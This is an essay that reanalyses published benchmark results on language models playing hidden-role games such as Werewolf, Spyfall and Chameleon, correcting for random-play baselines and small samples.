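Some pairs of models fit less neatly. The formula for Mini-Mafia implies that differences in log-odds grow with the villager's $v$, so they should vary between opponents. Log-odds are also very uncertain near the extremes. Llama 3.1 8B won 1 of 100 games against Grok 3 Mini, while DeepSeek V3.1 won 20, a difference of 3.2 in log-odds. Against GPT-4.1 Mini they won 20 and 58 respectively, a difference of 1.7. But a single win in 100 games is compatible with a true win rate of up to about 5%, which would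 reduce the first difference to 1.5.

For this reason, researchers shouldn't simply average log-odds calculated from small samples. Fitting a model such as $b+h_i-v_j$ to the wins and losses is better because it gives less weight to uncertain results. A record with no wins has log-odds of minus infinity. One solution is to add one win and one loss to every record, as Costa and Vicente do in a second analysis, so that 0 wins in 100 games becomes 1 in 102.

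Percentages are still the right scale for predicting how often a model will win with a given role mix, so the equal role weights in the opening example apply to win rates, not to log-odds. Log-odds are better for comparing a model's strength across roles or opponents whose average win rates are far apart. Between about 30% and 70%, differences on the two scales are nearly proportional, and a ten-percentage-point difference equals 0.40 to 0.44 in log-odds, or roughly 70 to 77 Elo points.

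## What published results show after correction

Eight of the ten models in He and colleagues' tournament rated higher as werewolves than as villagers. Part of each model's role gap comes from the rules, because random play also favours the werewolves in this six-player game. The ratings are therefore weaker evidence than they first appear for the common claim that language models deceive better than they detect.

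### Werewolf after subtracting random play

He and colleagues measured the role gap when every player moves at random and subtracted it from each model's own gap. A positive result means the model's ratings favour the werewolf side more than the rules do.

| Model | Role gap in Werewolf beyond random play (Elo) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | −57 |
| GPT-4o | −188 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −93 |
| Gemma3-27B | −36 |
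| Qwen3-32B | −36 |
| Gemma3-12B | +2 |
| Gemma3-4B | +255 |
| Qwen3-4B | +159 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −146 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −90 |
| Average | −23 |

After the gap under random play is subtracted, only three models have a positive gap, and one of those is just 2 Elo. The subtraction turned five positive gaps negative, so the gap under random play must lie between 93 and 146 Elo. At that gap, werewolves playing at random would win about 63% to 70% of games.

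The individual results are very uncertain. Each model played 27 games on each side, so its role gap has a margin of error of at least 185 Elo. Only Gemma3-4B and GPT-4o have gaps larger than that, and GPT-4o's is only slightly larger. The average rests on 270 games and has a margin of at least 40 Elo, so the true average could easily be zero rather than −23. The correction removes the werewolves' lead, but there is no good evidence that the models are better as villagers.

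A large positive gap can also come from playing badly as a villager. The two models with the largest gaps, Gemma3-4B and Qwen3-4B, cast 36% and 37% of their village votes for a werewolf, compared with the 42% and 43% expected from random voting. Gemma3-4B was not especially careful as a werewolf either. It cast 23% of its werewolf votes for its own partner, while GPT-5-mini never voted for its partner.

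Random play also wastes the seer's checks and the witch's potions, so a model that uses them well will look stronger as a villager even if it can't detect lies. To separate the two skills, the baseline would need a scripted seer and witch, with votes otherwise random.

### Five other hidden-role games

The same subtraction gives very different results in He and colleagues' other hidden-role games. The ranges in the table are inferred from how many models changed sign.

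| Game | Models stronger on the hidden side, raw | Hidden side's advantage under random play (Elo) | Average gap beyond random play (Elo) | Models stronger on the hidden side, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | 8 of 10 | 93 to 146 | −23 | 3 of 10 |
| Spyfall | 0 of 10 | below −268 | +169 | 10 of 10 |
| Chameleon | 10 of 10 | 200 | +138 | 9 of 10 |
| Undercover | 2 of 10 | 63 | −282 | 1 of 10 |
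| Resistance | 7 of 10 | −9 | +123 | 7 of 10 |
| Insider | 8 of 10 | 0 to 157 | +58 | 8 of 10 |

In Spyfall, everyone except the spy knows a secret location, and the spy has to blend in. All ten models rated lower as the spy, but a spy that plays at random does far worse, winning less than 18% of games. Relative to random play, every model does better as the spy than as a non-spy, so the lower raw ratings don't show that the models are poor at deception.

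The other players contributed to this result. Six models, playing as non-spies, named the location outright in 19% to 82% of their games, which left the spy with little to hide.

Chameleon is similar, except that the secret is a word and the rules favour the hidden player. Citizens give clues to show that they know the word, and a caught Chameleon can still try to guess it. The models' average gap shrinks from 338 Elo to 138 after the correction. Much of the remaining gap may come from citizens carelessly revealing the word. GPT-4o's citizens never gave the word as a clue, but they named it in the discussion in 96% of games, usually while explaining whom they suspected. Across all models, in games where nobody gave the word as a clue, a caught Chameleon guessed it 63% of the time if someone named it in the discussion and 15% of the time otherwise.

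In Undercover, most players (the civilians) receive one word and a minority (the Undercover players) receive a similar one, such as "telescope" and "microscope". The correction widens the civilians' average lead from 219 Elo to 282. As civilians, the strongest models cast 90% to 98% of their first-round votes against an Undercover player, compared with 40% by chance.

However, this is weak evidence that models are bad at deceiving, because nobody in Undercover is told which side they are on. Players with the minority word must first notice that the others are describing something else. Only GPT-5-mini regularly noticed and switched to describing the majority's word. Minority-word players who switched went out in the first round 19% of the time, compared with 37% for those who kept describing their own word.

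In the game Insider, a poor player can earn a good rating. Players try to find a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions, while one of them, the Insider, already knows it and steers the others. Everyone loses if nobody finds the word. Qwen3-1.7B's citizens asked such bad questions that the Insider usually had to name the word, which exposed the Insider. They caught the Insider in 76% of the games in which someone found the word, while GPT-5-mini's citizens, who found the word together, caught the Insider in only 26%.

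Across all six games, the models' average gap beyond random play is about +30 Elo, but the averages for individual games range from −282 to +169. A general claim that models deceive better than they detect therefore depends mostly on which games the researchers chose.

### A werewolf lead no larger than chance

In *CaM-Wolf*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested their Werewolf agent against other agents in text-only games. The werewolves won most games whichever model or method played them. The researchers accept that the better-informed side has a natural advantage, but attribute the size of the lead mainly to language-model agents' difficulty with incomplete and deceptive information.

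The game has seven players: two werewolves, a seer, a guardian who can protect one player each night, and three villagers. The werewolves win when they equal the other surviving players in number. When the same simple agent played both sides, the werewolves won 36 of 50 games with GPT-4o and 38 of 50 with Qwen2.5-72B. Their combined win rate was 74%, with an interval of 65% to 82%.

With a night kill first, six players remain at the first vote. The village then has only two votes, and both must hit a werewolf. The chance baseline depends on what the special roles do, as in the eight-player game:

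| What the special roles do | Werewolves' chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Village ignores the seer, guardian saves nobody | 91.7% |
| Village ignores the seer, guardian protects at random | 87.0% |
| Village believes the seer on the first morning, guardian saves nobody | 83.7% |
| Village believes the seer every morning, guardian protects the seer from the second night | 69.0% |

The random guardian helps the village here, although a random doctor slightly hurt it with eight players. One save leaves seven players at the first vote instead of six, which gives the village a third vote.

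Chance therefore accounts for all of the werewolves' lead. The models' villagers did better than villagers who guess and make little use of their special roles, and about as well as villagers who protect their seer and otherwise guess. If the game opened with a day vote instead, the werewolves would win 77.1% of games under random voting without special roles, which is still slightly more than they won in practice. Rules for tied votes or for protecting the same player twice could change these baselines, but only a large change would leave much of the lead unexplained.

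Zhang and colleagues may still be right about the agents' limits, because they have better evidence than the werewolves' lead in win rate, which doesn't prove the point. After the discussion on the second day, they asked each agent to name every other player's role. The simple Qwen agent got 22.4% right and their own agent 32.6%. Picking one of the four roles at random would give 25%. If the score covers all six other players, a plain villager who calls everyone else a plain villager would get 33%, so these agents were poor at identifying roles.

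The paper also suggests that human players can handle such uncertainty better than the agents, but its own test doesn't settle this. Sixteen volunteers each played five games with four agents in a smaller, five-player version. Across all roles, the volunteers won 45.2% of their games and the new agent won 46.8%. Comparing the agents with people would require human games under the seven-player rules and separate win rates for each side.

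### A training gain that mostly stands

Zhang and colleagues report an improvement that is easier to check because the roster and opponents stayed the same. They trained Qwen2.5-72B to base its guesses about roles on specific things other players had said or done, then compared it with the untrained Qwen agent in 50 games per side against each opponent.

| Opponent | Side played | Untrained | Trained | Difference in points (margin of error) |
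|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen agent | Villagers | 24% | 52% | 28 (18) |
| Untrained Qwen agent | Werewolves | 76% | 88% | 12 (15) |
| GPT-4o agent | Villagers | 18% | 38% | 20 (17) |
| GPT-4o agent | Werewolves | 70% | 82% | 12 (17) |

After correction, the villagers still improve against both untrained Qwen and GPT-4o. The agent was trained on games between untrained Qwen agents, so it could have learned just their habits, but the gain against GPT-4o suggests that it learned more than that.

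The werewolves' improvement could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues point out that the village side gained most, but the gap between the sides is smaller in log-odds. Against the Qwen agent, the villagers' gain is more than twice the werewolves' in percentage points, but only about 1.5 times as large in log-odds (1.23 against 0.84). With 50 games per side, the difference between the two log-odds gains could easily be due to chance.

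The same sample is too small for the paper's ablation study, which removes parts of the training or reasoning method one at a time. The full agent won 60% of its games across both sides, and the reduced versions won 50% to 59%. Even the largest difference, 10 points, is within its margin of error of about 12 points.

### From 55% to 72% against an unnamed opponent

In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report that training raised the werewolves' win rate from about 55% to 72%. They trained a small model, Qwen-3-4B, by having it play every role in the same game. Players on the winning side received a reward of 1 and those on the losing side 0, with a 25% reduction for players who were out early.

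The meaning of the 17-point difference depends on who played the villagers. The paper reports the result in one sentence, without naming the opponents or the number of games. It does say that the Werewolf tests used the same set-up as its tests of ordinary two-person conversations, where the trained model talked with the untrained one 100 times. So trained werewolves most likely won 72% of games against untrained villagers, compared with 55% for untrained werewolves against the same villagers.

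On that reading, training made the model a better werewolf by about 0.74 in log-odds, or 130 Elo. With 100 games before training and 100 after, the interval for the gain in win rate would be 4 to 30 percentage points. With 50 games each, the interval would include zero.

If the trained model played both sides instead, the result would mix its skill as a werewolf with its skill as a villager, as any self-play result does. Testing the trained villagers against untrained werewolves would help separate the two, but Jiang and colleagues don't report such a test.

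It's also unclear whether the games had the same length and roster before and after training. The paper says Werewolf has six or nine players, and one of its examples has three werewolves, which suggests that at least some games had nine players. With random voting, no special roles and a night kill before the first vote, the werewolves win 86.7% of six-player games with two werewolves and 96.9% of nine-player games with three. A change in the mix of six- and nine-player games could therefore change the win rate on its own.

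In the conversation tests, Jiang and colleagues kept up to two opening rounds from existing conversations and let the models finish them, with at most five turns per participant. If they prepared the Werewolf games in the same way, some games began after players had already spoken or died, and the turn limit may have cut others short. Role mix matters less because the figure describes a whole side, but the starting positions would have to match.

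Jiang and colleagues also compare werewolves who survived with those who didn't. Survivors hid their identity in 59% of interactions, compared with 35% for the others, and manipulated votes in 43%, compared with 26%. They take this as a sign that social skill wins games, but the comparison can't show which behaviour caused the survival, because trusting villagers make it easier for a werewolf both to survive and to mislead them. Asking trained and untrained werewolves to respond to the same recorded positions would be a better test.

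A strategy guide raised the win rate of GPT-5-mini's werewolves from 37% to 67%, and this result is easier to check. He et al. played 60 matched deals with the guide and 60 without it, always against villagers who didn't have one. The 30-point gain has a margin of error of only about 17 points, even if we ignore the matching.

The true gain is probably smaller than 30 points. GPT-5-mini revised the guide three times after further games, and the revised versions gave win rates of 47%, 55% and 50%. Either the revisions made the guide worse or the first result was partly luck. Another guide, which GPT-5-mini wrote from the rules alone and revised without playing, lowered the werewolves' win rate to 18%. Villagers voted to eliminate the werewolves who followed its advice to announce votes to see how others would react.

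### Which Foaster rankings the sample supports

Foaster's 2025 Werewolf benchmark rates each model separately as a wolf and as a villager, so role mix should not distort the rankings. Each game has six players, two of them wolves, and the village has a seer and a witch. The players elect a mayor, who breaks ties.

In Foaster's first round, each of seven models played ten matches against every other model, with balanced roles. Each model therefore played five games per role against each of six opponents, or 30 games per role. With that many games, the difference between two models' ratings in one role has a margin of error of about 175 Elo, and more if one of them wins nearly every game. Foaster later added more models.

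| Model | Rating as a wolf |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1508 |
| Grok 4 Fast Reasoning | 1242 |
| Kimi K2 0905 | 1172 |
| Kimi K2 | 1168 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1163 |
| Grok 4 | 1134 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1107 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1103 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1077 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 931 |

GPT-5's first place is well supported, since it leads the next model by 266 Elo and all the others by at least 336. GPT-OSS 120B is probably the weakest wolf, although it is only 146 Elo behind the next model. The seven models from Kimi K2 0905 down to Qwen3 235B are within 95 Elo of each other, so their order could be chance. Ten games per role for each pair would still not be enough to rank them, because the margin of error would only fall to about 125 Elo.

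The villager ratings have the same problem. Grok 4 has 1312, Grok 4 Fast Reasoning 1219, Kimi K2 0905 1162 and the original Kimi K2 1091. Of these four, only Grok 4 and the original Kimi K2 are far enough apart to rank with much confidence.

Differences between roles are even harder to measure, because they combine two uncertain ratings. Grok 4 rates 178 Elo lower as a wolf than as a villager, while the original Kimi K2 rates 77 higher. Comparing the two gaps removes any advantage that the rules give all wolves equally. The remaining 255-Elo difference is about as large as its margin of error, so it is only weak evidence that Grok 4 is relatively better as a villager.

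Foaster attributes part of the newer Kimi K2's higher villager rating to better wolf detection on the first day, with a rate of 45% compared with the older model's 27.5%. A random first elimination hits a wolf 40% of the time after a night kill and 33% if the witch saved the victim, so the newer model was close to chance and the older one somewhat below it. If each model played 40 games, the smallest number that gives exactly 27.5%, the 17.5-point rise has a margin of error of about 21 points and might not be an improvement.

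The benchmark also gives two versions of the wolves' winning condition, reaching parity with the villagers and outnumbering them. One published game continued with two wolves against two villagers, which suggests that the wolves had to outnumber them. The difference matters little for ranking wolves against each other, since they all played by the same rules, but it strongly affects comparisons between wolves and villagers. If the witch saves the first victim, six players vote on the first day, and the wolves' chance of winning under random voting is 91.7% if parity is enough and 62.5% if they must outnumber the villagers.

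### Seventy werewolf wins in a hundred games

In the WOLF benchmark of Agarwal and colleagues, the werewolves won 70 of 100 games, compared with the 77.1% expected from random voting without special roles.

Whether the werewolves beat chance depends on whether their win rate includes the 20 games with no declared winner. Leaving those games out raises the rate to 87.5%, with an interval of 78% to 93% that lies just above the baseline. But split votes exile nobody in WOLF, which also raises the baseline by an unknown amount.

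We therefore can't tell from the win rate even whether the models played the werewolf side better than chance. Researchers could narrow this down by checking the game logs to see why the 20 games had no winner, how often votes split, and how the other votes leaned.

### Summary of the corrected claims

| Claim | Raw result | Reference | Corrected result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models are better as werewolves than as villagers (He and colleagues) | 8 of 10 models | Random play favours werewolves by 93 to 146 Elo | 3 of 10 models, average −23 Elo | Shrinks to nothing |
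| Models are worse as spies in Spyfall (He and colleagues) | 10 of 10 models | Random spies trail by more than 268 Elo | Models do 169 Elo better as spies than random play predicts | Reverses |
| Models are better on the hidden side in Chameleon (He and colleagues) | Average lead of 338 Elo | Random play gives 200 Elo | Lead of 138 Elo | Shrinks |
| Models are better on the majority side in Undercover (He and colleagues) | Average lead of 219 Elo | Random play favours the hidden side by 63 Elo | Lead of 282 Elo | Stands |
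| The werewolves' lead shows the limits of language-model agents (Zhang and colleagues) | Werewolves win 74% | 69% to 92% under random voting, depending on the special roles | No lead beyond chance, though agents identified roles poorly | Cannot be decided from win rates |
| Training improves village play (Zhang and colleagues) | 24% to 52% | Same opponent and roster | Gain of 28 points, margin 18 | Stands |
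| Training improves werewolf play (Jiang and colleagues) | 55% to 72% | Probably the untrained model | Opponents, number of games and starting positions uncertain | Cannot be decided |
| A strategy guide improves werewolf play (He and colleagues) | 37% to 67% | Same model and deals, no guide | Gains of 10 to 18 points with revised guides | Stands, but probably smaller |
| GPT-5 is the best wolf (Foaster) | 266 Elo ahead | Same opponents and role | Lead probably larger than the margin of error | Stands |
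| The middle seven wolves can be ranked (Foaster) | 95 Elo from first to last | Margin of about 175 Elo | No reliable order | Cannot be decided |
| Werewolves win because models deceive better than they detect (Agarwal and colleagues) | 70 of 100 games | 77.1% under random voting without special roles | Between 70% and 90%, depending on 20 unfinished games | Cannot be decided |
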